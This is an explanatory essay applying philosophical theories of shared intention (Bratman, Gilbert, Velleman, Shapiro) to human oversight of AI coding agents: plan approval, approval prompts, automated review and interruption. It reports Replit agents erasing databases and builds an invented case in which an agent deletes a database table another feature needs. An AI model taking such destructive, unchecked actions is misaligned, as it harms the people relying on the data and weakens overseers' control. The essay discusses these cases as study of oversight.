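# When a Human Overseeing an AI Agent Shares Its Intentions

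## Approving an AI agent's work, and what it means to share an intention

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions with tools over several steps. Much of the evidence on how people work with AI agents comes from software development. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or something stops it. It may ask the developer to accept a plan or allow a single action. The overseer is the person who can approve, correct or stop the work, and is usually the person who set the task. When the work depends on a person's decision at one or more points, it has a "human in the loop".

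Companies and researchers often describe this arrangement as collaboration. When the overseer clicks "approve", are the person and the AI agent now doing something together, or has the person only given a program permission to continue?

Philosophers have debated since the late 1980s what separates doing something together from doing similar things side by side. They call what two or more participants do together "joint action" and whatever makes it intentional "shared intention," but they disagree about what shared intention is. Legal writers have started to ask the same question about AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's conditions for cooperation and concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The paper leaves open whether the activity is ever really shared, and uses the conditions to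 identify where the appearance of shared activity differs from the facts and who should then answer for the harm.

### Where a person enters the work

A person can shape an AI agent's work before the task begins. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some spent a lot of time on standing instructions. One maintained a file that explains the project to the AI agent and called it "the most important asset"; another kept a list of things the AI agent must never delete. Others just used the default settings. Several doubted that they had much control either way, because AI agents don't always follow their instructions.

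In Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, the overseer can switch on a planning mode in which the AI agent explores the project and writes a plan but normally makes no edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, the overseer can then accept the plan and let the work run, accept it and review each edit, or keep planning. The overseer can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often went through several rounds of planning. They asked why the AI agent proposed two classes when one might do, split large tasks into smaller ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they meant.

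This is also where people make most of their decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It attributed to the person about 70% of planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. An AI model made these attributions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

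Once work starts, the overseer may see approval prompts, where they are asked to allow or refuse one action before the AI agent carries it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompts cover most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's AI agent for programming, similarly has an "approval policy" that controls when it must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. People who see many prompts tend to develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. In many sessions, automated review now replaces the prompts, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe. The reviewer is usually a second AI model that allows or blocks actions.

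The overseer can also interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a person's message and its next stop. Experienced users interrupted in about 9%, although they were about twice as likely to let whole sessions run without manual approval. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In 32% of the interruptions the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements midway.

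Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often (35% of these stops) to offer the person a choice between approaches, and in 11% of cases to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These exchanges look more like cooperation than permission prompts do, because the person answers a question about how to proceed. The interviews suggest less cooperation between these stops. Most of the developers rarely watched an AI agent at work, and one found that redirecting it mid-task failed, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start over.

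Finally, developers review the result. They compare the old code with the new, run tests, and ask for corrections. How much they read depends on what is at stake. One interviewee approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the AI agent "run wild". At this stage, a reviewer can demand repairs but can no longer refuse an action, which matters if the agent has deleted something.

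### What an intention is

Whether any of these exchanges produces a shared intention depends on what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes three related uses of the word. A developer may intend to remove a feature next week, she may type a command with the intention of removing it, and she may remove it intentionally rather than by accident. Plan approval mostly concerns the first of these, an intention for the future, because the overseer accepts the steps before any are carried out.

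Someone who forms an intention of this kind settles a question. Before the developer decides, she weighs reasons for removing the feature and for keeping it. Afterwards she treats the matter as closed unless something new comes up. Bratman, who built the most influential theory on this idea, calls people "planning creatures" in *Two Faces of Intention*. He points out that they sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally, a choice that desire alone could not explain.

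A decision also raises new questions. Someone who has decided to remove the feature on Tuesday still has to work out how, and has to keep Tuesday free. Plans are usually partial at first, and people fill them in as the time approaches. Bratman argues that this works only if people meet certain demands of consistency. It is irrational to intend two things that one believes cannot both happen, or to intend an end but refuse to intend the steps one believes necessary for it. These demands don't apply to wishes. A person can want to spend the same evening at home and at the theater without being irrational, but cannot sensibly plan to do both.

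An intention also differs from a prediction. Many philosophers think that people who intend to do something must believe they will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. But people can believe they will do something without intending it. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He knows that the people inside will drink poison, but he intends only to pump the water and collect his pay. Most people would still say that he poisons the household intentionally, so a person can do something intentionally, and bear the blame for it, without having intended it.

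### Acting together and acting alike

John Searle's 1990 shelter example is the standard way to separate joint action from matching behavior. Ludwig (2007) quotes it in full in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People are sitting on the grass in various parts of a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to reach the shelter and would do so whatever the rest did. In a second scene, the people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography calls for them to converge on one point. Searle supposes that their bodies move exactly as the bodies of the people in the rain did. Only the dancers are doing something together, even if the people escaping the rain take care not to collide.

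Since the movements are the same, Searle looks for the difference in what the participants intend. A dancer runs because "we" are performing this part of the piece, and her intention to run depends on that larger one. Someone running to get out of the rain has no such larger intention. If Searle is right, we can't tell from the log of a session with an AI agent whether the work was joint. The log contains the request, the plan, the commands and the clicks, and these could be identical whether there was real cooperation or a person merely let a program run.

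The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* records two doubts about the diagnosis. First, philosophers in Anscombe's tradition explain intention through intentional action rather than as a separate inner state, so they need not accept that the difference lies inside anyone's head. Second, some groups may do things jointly that no member intends. One possible example is people who damage the environment as a side effect of their separate projects, although it is disputable whether they really act together. Both doubts are consistent with the view, accepted by almost everyone in the debate, that the dancers act together and the people in the rain do not.

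The contrast is easy to miss in ordinary language. Ludwig observes that "we sang the national anthem" can mean that each person sang it or that they sang it together, and that the second reading implies the first but not the reverse. Similarly, a developer who tells a colleague "we removed the old feature last night", meaning herself and an AI agent, has not said whether they did it together.

People can have a common goal without sharing an intention. In 1988 the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed, roughly, that people share an intention when each intends to do her part toward some result, believes that the result is achievable, and believes that everyone else in the group believes so too. Searle replied with the example of a class of business school graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfish conduct benefits humanity through the "invisible hand" of the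 market. Each sets out to help humanity by getting rich. They have the same goal and the right beliefs about one another, but they are not pursuing the goal together. Searle argued that one cannot add the missing cooperation simply by saying that each intends to do her part "in our joint action", because joint action is what needed explaining.

In a smaller case, also from Searle, Smith pours the ingredients of a hollandaise sauce while Jones stirs. If each has merely noticed what the other is doing and is taking advantage of it, they have not intentionally made the sauce together, even though both wanted it and helped make it. This resembles a session in which the overseer clicks through approval prompts to get her result and the AI agent treats the prompts as obstacles that her clicks happen to remove.

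Sharing an intention also takes more than agreeing on the name of the task. Two people may both intend to paint a house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman concludes that they do not yet share an intention to paint it, because their plans cannot both succeed. People who share an intention can still have different reasons for it. Members of rival parties, for example, pass laws together while finding each other's motives unacceptable. An overseer and an AI agent could therefore remove a feature together for different reasons, so a difference in motive does not by itself settle whether they share an intention.

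Another difficulty follows from the idea that intending settles a question. David Velleman pointed out that a person can intend only what she takes to be hers to settle. Whether two friends have dinner together is up to both of them, so it is hard to see how either one can intend it. An overseer and an AI agent are on less equal terms than the two friends, because the overseer can usually stop everything and so has much more to settle than a dinner companion does.

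### An invented example

The following case is invented. An online bookshop has retired a feature that let customers publish reading lists. A developer asks an AI agent to remove the feature and its data. The AI agent reads the code and proposes six steps:

1. find every part of the program that uses reading lists;
2. remove the pages and buttons;
3. remove the server code behind them;
4. remove the tests for that code;
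5. delete the feature's tables from the database;
6. run the remaining tests and publish the new version.

The developer reads and accepts the steps, then gets sixty approval prompts, one for each action. The 52nd shows a command that deletes a table of saved books. The shop built this table for the reading lists, but a separate feature that emails customers when a book is back in stock still needs it. Step five mentions "the feature's tables" without listing them, and the prompt shows the table's name but doesn't mention the emails. The developer clicks "approve", and the emails stop.

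In that version the developer approves every action. In another, she approves only the plan. She accepts the same six steps, turns the prompts off and works on something else while automated review checks the actions. The review does not stop the deletion, and she discovers the loss when she reviews the result. In the last version, she writes her request in the evening and goes home. The AI agent draws up the same six steps and carries them out overnight. Nobody reads the plan or any of the commands before she opens a summary in the morning.

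The first two versions correspond to replies that Claude Code offers when it presents a plan. The accident is plausible, since Dhanorkar and colleagues mention cases in which an AI agent from the company Replit erased databases. But Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions AI agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible.

The commands and the damage are the same in all three versions. As in Searle's park example, any difference between acting together and acting alone would have to come from something else.

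### Four positions

One position, which draws on Bratman, is that the developer and the AI agent share an intention if each intends that they remove the feature together and their plans for doing so fit together. Margaret Gilbert's theory requires a joint commitment, which the participants make together and none of them can cancel alone. Others think the developer is using a tool, because an AI agent lacks the intentions or commitments required to be a partner. The remaining position is that the developer delegates the work by setting the goal and authorizing the AI agent to choose and carry out the means, so the agent acts on her behalf rather than together with her.

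## The view that sharing an intention means having interlocking plans

On this view, two participants can share an intention without a group mind or any special kind of commitment. They need only the kind of intention each could have alone, as long as each one's intention includes the other's part and the two intentions depend on each other in the right way. The view is easy to try out on the bookshop example because plans and steps are what a developer and an AI agent most obviously exchange.

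### From one person's plans to two

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman builds on the idea that people make partial plans and fill them in over time. Besides consistency among plans, he relies on the norms of means-end coherence, which requires people to settle on the necessary steps in time, and stability, which requires them to keep a decision unless they learn something new.

People use shared intentions to coordinate their actions and planning, and to limit what they bargain about. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) gives the example of a couple who intend to cook dinner together. They may argue about what to cook, but their intention limits the argument to dinner. Bratman looks for individual intentions that would produce this coordination if each person followed the norms for her own plans. He proposes that each person's plan includes the other person. If a traveler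 intends that she and a friend get to Boston by a route that works for both, her plan becomes incoherent if she ignores his. She therefore has a reason to coordinate with him that doesn't depend on owing him anything.

Sharing an intention takes more than coordination. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue alongside a stranger. All three keep a similar pace and avoid collisions, and each knows what the others are doing. The stranger may even be looking for a way to hold the friends up. He expects all three to go on walking down the street, but he doesn't intend it, and he would not help if one of them stumbled.

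### The five building blocks

Bratman explains the building blocks with two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together.

Each traveler intends that the two of them travel to Boston together, which is the joint aim. To keep his account of joint action from being circular, Bratman uses "together" in a thin sense that also covers two strangers on the same plane, and relies on the other blocks to distinguish the travelers from the strangers. Even so, the joint aim gives each traveler some reason to help the other, for instance with the luggage, because each intends the other's journey as well as her own.

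Their intentions also interlock, in that each intends that they get there partly through the other's intention to go. A man who plans to get his companion to Boston by throwing him into a car trunk has the joint aim, but his plan bypasses his companion's intention.

Each also intends that their sub-plans mesh and that each respond to the other's plans and actions in ways that keep the trip on course. Suppose that one of them means to drive and the other tricks him into taking the train. He still travels, as he intended, but his companion has overridden his plan to drive. The sub-plans need not fit from the start. In a lecture, Bratman (2014) pointed out that the intention to make them fit can frame the bargaining over them, so two people who disagree about whether to drive or take the train can already share the intention to go.

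The next condition is that each will keep her intention, other things equal, if and only if the other keeps his. Bratman gives three possible grounds for this: the trip would be no fun alone, neither could board the plane without the other's help, or the two have exchanged promises. He does not require either intention to start because of the other. Such a requirement would be puzzling, since each person would have to wait for the other to begin.

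Finally, each traveler can learn most of this from evidence, including that the other has these intentions and that their intentions depend on each other. Otherwise, the two could hardly plan the details together.

These intentions are complicated, and Bratman concedes that few people have them consciously in mind. Someone may think only "we're doing this together" and show the rest in how he is disposed to react, such as with an "oh darn it!" when he notices that he has let his partner down. So what an AI agent does when it discovers that it has spoiled the developer's part of the work would be better evidence than a sentence about "us" in its written reasoning.

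### How one participant can intend what both will do

David Velleman objected that people can intend only what they believe is up to them to settle, and neither of two friends can settle alone what both will do. In reply, Bratman describes a case in which each friend knows that both intend to take a trip, that each intention will last only as long as the other, and that they will go if both last. Each friend then helps to keep the other's intention in place by keeping her own, and the trip follows. Each can correctly think that she controls whether they go, although her control works through the other's free decision.

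The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares intending a joint action, which depends partly on what a partner does, to intending to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon. Nobody controls the weather, but someone who can reasonably predict sunshine can form the intention. The entry also raises the worry that treating a partner as something to predict, like the weather, may be incompatible with acting with her. It notes that predicting someone's action does not make the action involuntary. Raimo Tuomela, reviewing Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency*, prefers to avoid the difficulty. In his own account, people intend only their own actions, so each participant intends only to perform her share.

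The answer applies unevenly to an overseer and an AI agent. The developer can predict that the AI agent will continue while she allows it, and she can usually stop it, so she hardly needs persistence to see the outcome as hers to settle. Bratman briefly allows for this, remarking that in "special asymmetric cases" someone who can control how another person acts can intend that the person act that way. But the remark explains only the controller's intention. The AI agent has no control over whether the developer keeps wanting the feature gone. It can predict from her request that she will, but then her intention is to the AI agent roughly what the sunshine is to the person at the beach. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, says that Bratman and Gilbert both want to explain how people regard each other as partners, and so as "more than elements of a background of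 circumstances".

### Testing the bookshop example

The building blocks apply only if an AI agent can have intentions, including some about what it and the developer do together. *Acting with AI* denies that current AI systems form such joint intentions. To compare the three versions below, we will assume for now that they can, and that a goal counts as an intention if the AI agent plans for it and avoids steps that conflict with it.

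| Building block | She approves every action | She approves only the plan | She goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint aim | Holds | Holds during planning, less clearly afterward | Doubtful: she intends that the AI agent remove the feature |
| Interlocking | Holds if her clicks express what she intends | Holds through the plan she accepted | Weak: only her request connects the two |
| Mesh and responsiveness | Fails if she clicks without reading | Holds during planning, fails once work starts | Fails |
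| Persistence | Partial: the work stops when the clicks stop | Fails unless she tells the AI agent | Fails overnight |
| Openness | Holds | Holds for the plan | Mostly fails: nobody reads the plan in time |
| First to fail | Responsiveness, or persistence if she reads carefully | Responsiveness | Joint aim |

In the overnight version, the first problem is the joint aim. The developer writes a request, and her plan for the evening includes nothing more for her to do about the reading lists. She intends that the AI agent remove them, which is the one-sided intention in Bratman's remark about control. One could reply that writing the request was her part. The first clear failure would then be responsiveness, because neither of them can adjust to the other while she is asleep.

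The version with only plan approval comes closer to a shared intention. If the developer read the six steps and the AI agent would have revised them at her request, the two were responding to each other's plans. But she then turned to other work. Bratman uses the term "prepackaged cooperation" for cases in which each party follows a fixed plan and pays no attention to the other. Shapiro explains it with two singers who plan a duet together, then each come in by looking at a watch rather than by listening. The developer and the AI agent may likewise have shared only the planning.

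When the developer answers sixty approval prompts, whether she is responding to the AI agent's work depends on why she clicks, which the log may not show. If she reads each command, considers whether it belongs to the removal and would refuse one that did not, she is responding to the agent's work even when she makes a mistake. If she clicks only because a prompt has appeared, the agent is responding to her but she is not responding to it.

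Bratman requires each participant to intend that their plans fit together, but people can intend this and fail. The lost table therefore doesn't settle whether the developer and the AI agent shared an intention, even though the developer's plan to go on emailing customers and the agent's plan to delete the table could not both succeed. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig describes Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and moving clockwise. They misunderstand each other about where Jake starts, but the house gets painted anyway. Ludwig thinks they painted it together intentionally, and concludes that the theory needs a margin for error.

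The bookshop is a harder case than the house, because Sue and Jake got what they wanted and the developer lost something she needed. Someone who intends their plans to fit with another person's will normally make some effort to find conflicts. The first step of the plan was to find every part of the program that uses reading lists, and a search based on that wording could easily have missed the email feature, which uses only the table. An AI agent that intended to fit in with the developer's other plans would have checked what else used each table before deleting it, or would have asked her. The developer could also have asked when she read "the feature's tables" and saw no list of them.

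In the version with prompts, however, there was still openness despite the accident. Openness concerns the participants' intentions, not every fact about the database. At the 52nd prompt, the AI agent's intention to delete this table was visible, and nobody had hidden anything.

### When the overseer stops caring

Suppose that while the work is going on, the shop's manager decides to keep the reading lists after all. The developer hears this and no longer intends to remove them.

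If she is approving every action, she stops clicking and the AI agent waits. This looks like persistence, as in Bratman's case of two travelers who cannot board the plane without each other's help. But the work depends on her clicks, and she can keep clicking after she has dropped the intention. If she approves three more commands out of habit before she remembers the manager's decision, the AI agent carries them out. If she approved only the plan, it continues until she sends a message or stops it. In the overnight version, if the manager calls her at home, the AI agent may spend hours working toward a goal that no person still has.

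A human colleague who had agreed to do the job overnight might also carry on because she had not heard that the developer had dropped out. Persistence therefore has to concern what someone would do on learning that the other had dropped out. An AI agent that stops when told to has some of this disposition, but it may have fewer ways to learn. A colleague might run into the manager or read an announcement, and a sensible one would then stop without waiting for the developer to tell her. An AI agent that sees only its own session knows what the developer last wrote, which may no longer be what she intends.

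The developer's intention should also depend on the AI agent's, but this dependence is weak in all three versions. If the AI agent gives up, the developer will probably start another session or remove the feature herself. Shapiro discusses a similar difficulty with three friends, Abel, Baker and Charlie, who are planning a party that any two of them could throw, so nobody's intention seems to depend on any one friend's. He suggests a reply on Bratman's behalf: if Abel drops out, the other two can no longer intend that the three of them throw the party, and must form a new intention that the two of them throw it. The developer's intention that she and this AI agent remove the feature likewise ends when the AI agent quits, even though she still wants the feature gone. On this reply the condition is met, but meeting it shows very little, because someone's intention to cut down a tree with a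 particular saw also ends when the saw breaks.

Even full persistence is weaker than a promise. Smith points out that any participant can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind at will, by dropping her own part of it. Gilbert regards this as a defect, because she thinks participants owe each other more. On Bratman's theory, an overseer's freedom to call off the work at any moment does not by itself prevent her from sharing an intention.

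### What a failed condition proves

Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency": when all the building blocks are present and working properly, there is normally joint action, but people might also act together without meeting these conditions. He allows that it may be best to say that shared intention can take several forms. The failures in the table therefore rule out only this way of sharing an intention.

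Ludwig thinks that some of the building blocks are unnecessary even for Bratman's purpose. He imagines people in a high-stakes situation who each intend that they act together, by way of one another's intentions and plans. They doubt that they will succeed, and their intentions do not in fact depend on each other. If they nevertheless carry out what they intended, he argues, they did it together, so persistence and openness were not part of what made it joint. Adding these two to a sufficient condition leaves it sufficient, but so would adding that everyone wears an orange hat. He grants that persistence and openness, unlike the hats, make the arrangement more stable. If he is right, the AI agent's night of pointless work shows that the arrangement was fragile, and any argument that the intention was not shared has to be based on the joint aim, interlocking and mesh.

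Sharing an intention may not require responsiveness during the work either. Ludwig's examples include saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, and two devoted readers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet although neither would help if the other faltered. The saboteur example gives some support for finding a shared intention in the version with only plan approval, since the saboteurs also settle a plan and then part. But each saboteur leaves to carry out a share of the mission, while the developer goes back to unrelated work. Her only remaining task is to review the result, and it is hard to say whether that counts as a share in removing the feature.

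Sharing an intention does seem to require plans that mesh to some degree. Ludwig describes two gangsters from rival families in Miami, each with orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to a certain deserted lot, and each is confident of winning there. Both intend that they go to New York, and their plans fit perfectly until they arrive at the lot, but they do not share an intention to go. Ludwig admits that he cannot say exactly where the line is between this case and imperfect cooperation. He suggests that the participants must at least intend to agree on their roles at the time of action, within a margin of error. An overseer who reads the plan and the prompts could meet that standard. One who clicks through them has not tried to find out what she is agreeing to, and the overnight developer has left the AI agent to work out its own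 role.

### Conductors, captains and overseers

The theory's other limit is that Bratman's 2014 book deals with small groups of adults "in the absence of asymmetric authority relations within those groups", as Tuomela reports. This leaves out Bratman's earlier examples of an orchestra with a conductor, a school trip led by a teacher, and an exchange in which a language teacher guides a novice. Smith notes that the book also sets aside groups that belong to a legal institution and groups whose members change. A developer who works for a company, can overrule the AI agent, and could replace it halfway through the task falls outside the theory on all three counts.

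Bratman may have left such cases out only to keep the problem manageable. But *Practical Intersubjectivity and Normative Guidance*, a commentary on the book, suggests a more basic reason to exclude them. It proposes that people share intentions to share power as well as to coordinate. If so, one-sided control would count against their sharing an intention, however well their plans fit together.

Shapiro is more optimistic. He imagines friends who sailed together from New York to Nova Scotia but coordinated badly in storms and lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine. For their second trip, they make one of the group captain. It would be odd to say they no longer sail together, since they chose a captain to sail together better. Shapiro therefore treats authority as another way to produce a mesh. Equals have to bargain until their plans fit, but a captain can also give an order, and the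 crew then revise their plans to match. He says the captain's and crew's intentions interlock "vertically". The captain intends that the crew adopt her orders as sub-plans and adjust their other plans accordingly, the crew intend to do so, and everyone knows this. The crew may respond to her orders rather than to one another, so Shapiro drops the requirement that everyone respond to everyone else during the action.

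An overseer who writes "don't touch the saved books" is giving an order in this sense. If the AI agent adopts it and changes its plan, she has used her authority to make their plans mesh. Approval usually works in the opposite direction, with the AI agent drafting the steps and the overseer approving them. Shapiro's captain has to know what the crew intend, because it would be a disaster if she planned to dock in Maine and they planned to dock in Nova Scotia. A captain who approved every course the crew proposed would keep her authority but do nothing to make the plans fit. In the version with sixty prompts, the developer exercised her authority sixty times, but she approved the command at the 52nd prompt, where a refusal would have prevented the conflict.

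Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, also allows that one person can direct another in a joint action. In his example, a colleague telephones and asks him to find a document in their office. She sends him to the filing cabinet, then to the bookshelf, then to her desk, where he finds it. Story says that they searched together, although she deliberated and he looked, because he took up her intentions and acted on them without deciding independently what to do. He argues that young children similarly join in actions by adopting the intentions of more competent partners who manage the interaction for them. A developer who steers an AI agent step by step resembles the caller. In the overnight version, the developer says once what she wants and leaves, and the AI agent decides how to do it.

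Shapiro's account of large organizations requires even less of the participants. In another of his examples, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Neither cares about the house. When Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting, Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. If Charlie changes his mind and they finish, Shapiro says, they have painted the house together intentionally, although neither of them intended that they paint it. They share a plan that Abel designed and that each accepts, which includes letting the other do his part. Shapiro presents the case as a counterexample because he reads Bratman's conditions as necessary. If they were only sufficient, the case would not refute them, but it would still show another way in which people can act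 together.

This second way of sharing an intention may fit two AI agents better than it fits an AI agent and its overseer. Two AI agents with separate parts in one plan could share an intention as Baker and Charlie do, whether or not either cares about the result. The developer is more like Abel, who wanted the house painted and arranged it but did none of the painting. To count as acting together with the AI agent, she would need her own part in the plan, such as deciding which tables to delete, and none of the six steps in the bookshop example gives her one.

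An approval within an organization can also take effect regardless of what the person giving it was thinking. In one of Shapiro's examples, a bank manager's "Approved" stamp on a loan application takes effect whatever the manager intended by it, because the others in the bank have accepted a rule that it does. A click can authorize a deletion in the same way, so the authorization is poor evidence that the person who clicked shared an intention with anyone.

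Bratman turned to institutions in 2022. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that Bratman counts an institution as intending whatever its rules of procedure favor. The bookshop might then intend the deletion even if the developer and the AI agent share no intention. Brown objects that Bratman cannot say what counts as an institution's evidence. One employee might know, for example, that the emails depend on the table. Counting everything that any employee knows as the shop's evidence would include far too much, but counting only what enters the approval procedure would let the shop keep inconvenient facts out by ignoring them.

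According to Roth's (2023) review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people in an institution who share the intention or policy behind a rule from a penumbra of people to whom the rule applies but who do not share it. Those in the penumbra may conform because it is convenient or because resisting would leave them worse off. Suppose the bookshop's engineers adopt a rule that AI agents must get approval before they delete data. The engineers are the kernel, and an AI agent that asks for approval only because its software would otherwise block the command belongs, at most, in the penumbra. It can follow the rule perfectly without sharing an intention with the person who approves.

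## The view that sharing an intention requires a joint commitment

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that people who share an intention always owe each other something, whereas two people's plans can fit together well without either owing the other anything. In her main example, Queenie and Rom are walking several miles to shop in a nearby town. When Queenie slows down, Rom asks her to hurry up, in a tone of mild rebuke, and she apologizes and walks faster. Later she stops and announces that she is going no further. Rom will probably think that she can't just decide that. If she asked why not, he would only have to point out that they are on their way to the shops.

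### How people become jointly committed

According to Gilbert, people share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which means they are committed to act, as far as they can, like a single person who has that intention. To create this commitment, each participant must be ready to be committed together with the others and must openly express that readiness. The joint commitment exists once all of them have done so and know it. The simplest way to make one is to agree ("Shall we go to London together?" "Okay!"). Two people might also make one by exchanging pleased glances when someone tells them to go to London, then starting to plan the trip.

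A person can cancel their own decision alone, but the participants in a joint commitment make it together, so normally they can cancel it only together.

Gilbert offers three tests for any account of shared intention. One of them, the disjunction criterion, says that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to carry it out. In her example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up Ned secretly decides to go only halfway. When a passerby asks how far they are going, Olive answers that their intention is to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, and would still be true if Olive had secretly given up too.

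Under the concurrence criterion, participants need one another's agreement to change or cancel a shared intention, or to release anyone from it, unless they have a special background understanding. Queenie can stop walking, but her decision alone doesn't make stopping blameless.

The obligation criterion adds that each participant owes it to the others to act in ways that suit the shared intention. Gilbert means "owes" strictly. Rom has a claim to Queenie's walking as something already, in a sense, his, which gives him the standing to demand it and to rebuke her if she stops. He can have this standing and still be wrong to use it, for example if criticism would make Queenie seriously ill.

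Bratman's interlocking intentions seem to fail the last two tests, because people can drop them at will and owe nobody anything just for having them. The three tests would make it easier for an AI agent to share an intention in one way, because it would not need a private intention that the reading lists disappear, provided that it was bound to help remove them. They would also make it harder, because the agent would have to be the kind of thing that a commitment can bind.

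### From "I will if you will" to "Approved"

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) develops a related proposal to answer his own worry that two people cannot both settle the same question. He starts with a man in an armchair who wants some exercise but feels lethargic. The man announces, "I'm going out for a walk." If he doesn't go, he will have said something false, and this may be enough to get him out of the chair. Velleman takes from Searle the idea that an intention is a representation that causes behavior by representing itself as causing it. The announcement fits that description, which doesn't require an intention to be inside someone's head, so people could have spoken or written intentions.

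Suppose one person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and another replies, "Then I will." Each commits herself on condition that the other commits too. If each were waiting for the other to act, neither would leave. The reply meets the first speaker's condition, and the word "then" shows that the second speaker's condition has also been met. Velleman argues that the two remarks amount to a single statement that both will go, which helps cause them to go. Neither has decided for the other, since each has given the other a say over her own behavior.

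Velleman credited Gilbert's early work with the idea that a joint commitment is made out of conditional personal ones, but Gilbert denies this. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, doubts that such conditional commitments commit anyone. If Bob's commitment depends on Sue's, and Sue's on Bob's, then Bob's depends on itself. Two people who each intend to shoot if the other does don't yet have a reason to shoot rather than not. Rachar has since defended conditional intentions as genuine commitments, if they have the right properties.

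Plan approval looks much like these exchanges. Gilbert thinks people make a joint decision by proposing and accepting a plan, and in the bookshop example the AI agent presents six steps and the developer accepts them. Velleman's version seems to suit an AI agent even better, because the intention could lie in the written exchange. A language model produces each new step from the text so far, so a plan in that text helps cause the actions it describes. But Velleman adds in a note that an intention must itself come partly from a desire to see it fulfilled, and it is much less clear that an AI agent meets that condition.

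The developer's half of the exchange has a more obvious gap. "Then I will" commits the speaker to go for a walk, whereas "Approved" settles what the AI agent will do but not what the developer will do, so it is closer to "You may go for a walk." Velleman contrasts sharing an intention with the position of a boss, who can decide what both people will do. Roth's circle doesn't arise here, but only because the developer has made no commitment that the AI agent's commitment could depend on.

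The overseer could make a joint commitment with the AI agent. Suppose the agent offers to put off deleting any tables if she sends a list of the ones that other features use, and she agrees. Each has then committed to something because the other has. If she forgets the list and the work stalls, she has failed to do her part.

Reading the plan also matters because Gilbert requires participants to be ready as well as to say so. A developer who accepts the six steps unread may be ready for the reading lists to be removed, but it is doubtful that she is ready for these steps. In the overnight version, she doesn't respond to the plan.

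Even when both sides are paying full attention, it is unclear how readiness becomes commitment. Roth (2018), in *Interpersonal Obligation in Joint Action*, points out that people can all be ready to share an intention without yet sharing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that expressing readiness to one another is already a joint action, which would make the theory circular. Clicking "accept" starts the AI agent's work, but that doesn't by itself show a joint commitment, since pressing a button also starts a washing machine.

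### Whether the overseer may stop the work alone

Oversight requires that the developer can stop the AI agent at any time without its consent. Under the concurrence criterion, neither participant may withdraw without the other's agreement. The developer may still be able to stop the agent, so the conflict is over whether she wrongs it by doing so. Suppose the developer and the AI agent are jointly committed when the shop's manager decides to keep the reading lists. If the developer halts the work without asking the agent, she has wronged it, and it has the standing to demand that she carry on. Few people responsible for oversight would want an AI agent to treat a stop command as a wrong against it.

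One solution is to build the right to stop into the commitment. In a variant of Gilbert's story, Queenie is unsure about walking all the way, so Rom agrees beforehand that she may stop whenever she likes. When she stops, he has already concurred. A stop button that both sides know about could give the developer the same right. The AI agent would not need a matching right, since Rom has none. The advance permission is itself an agreement, so the AI agent could not withdraw it alone halfway through the job, and an overseer would want that assurance.

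Roth thinks such exceptions put Gilbert in a dilemma. If people can waive the concurrence condition and still act together, something else must make their action joint, and that might explain the ordinary cases too. If they can't, Gilbert has to explain why the exceptions look so much like acting together.

The dilemma is less serious when people waive only a little. Queenie may stop when she likes, but while she is walking Rom can still tell her to hurry up. The developer's exemption is usually much wider. She can stop the work, change the goal, reject a step or ignore a question, and nobody thinks the AI agent has grounds for complaint. Gilbert could treat this as she treats Bratman's example of two duet singers who each reserve the right to change their minds. Gilbert suggests that the singers have a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. But if the developer may always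 proceed as if she owes nothing, it is hard to see in what sense she is committed.

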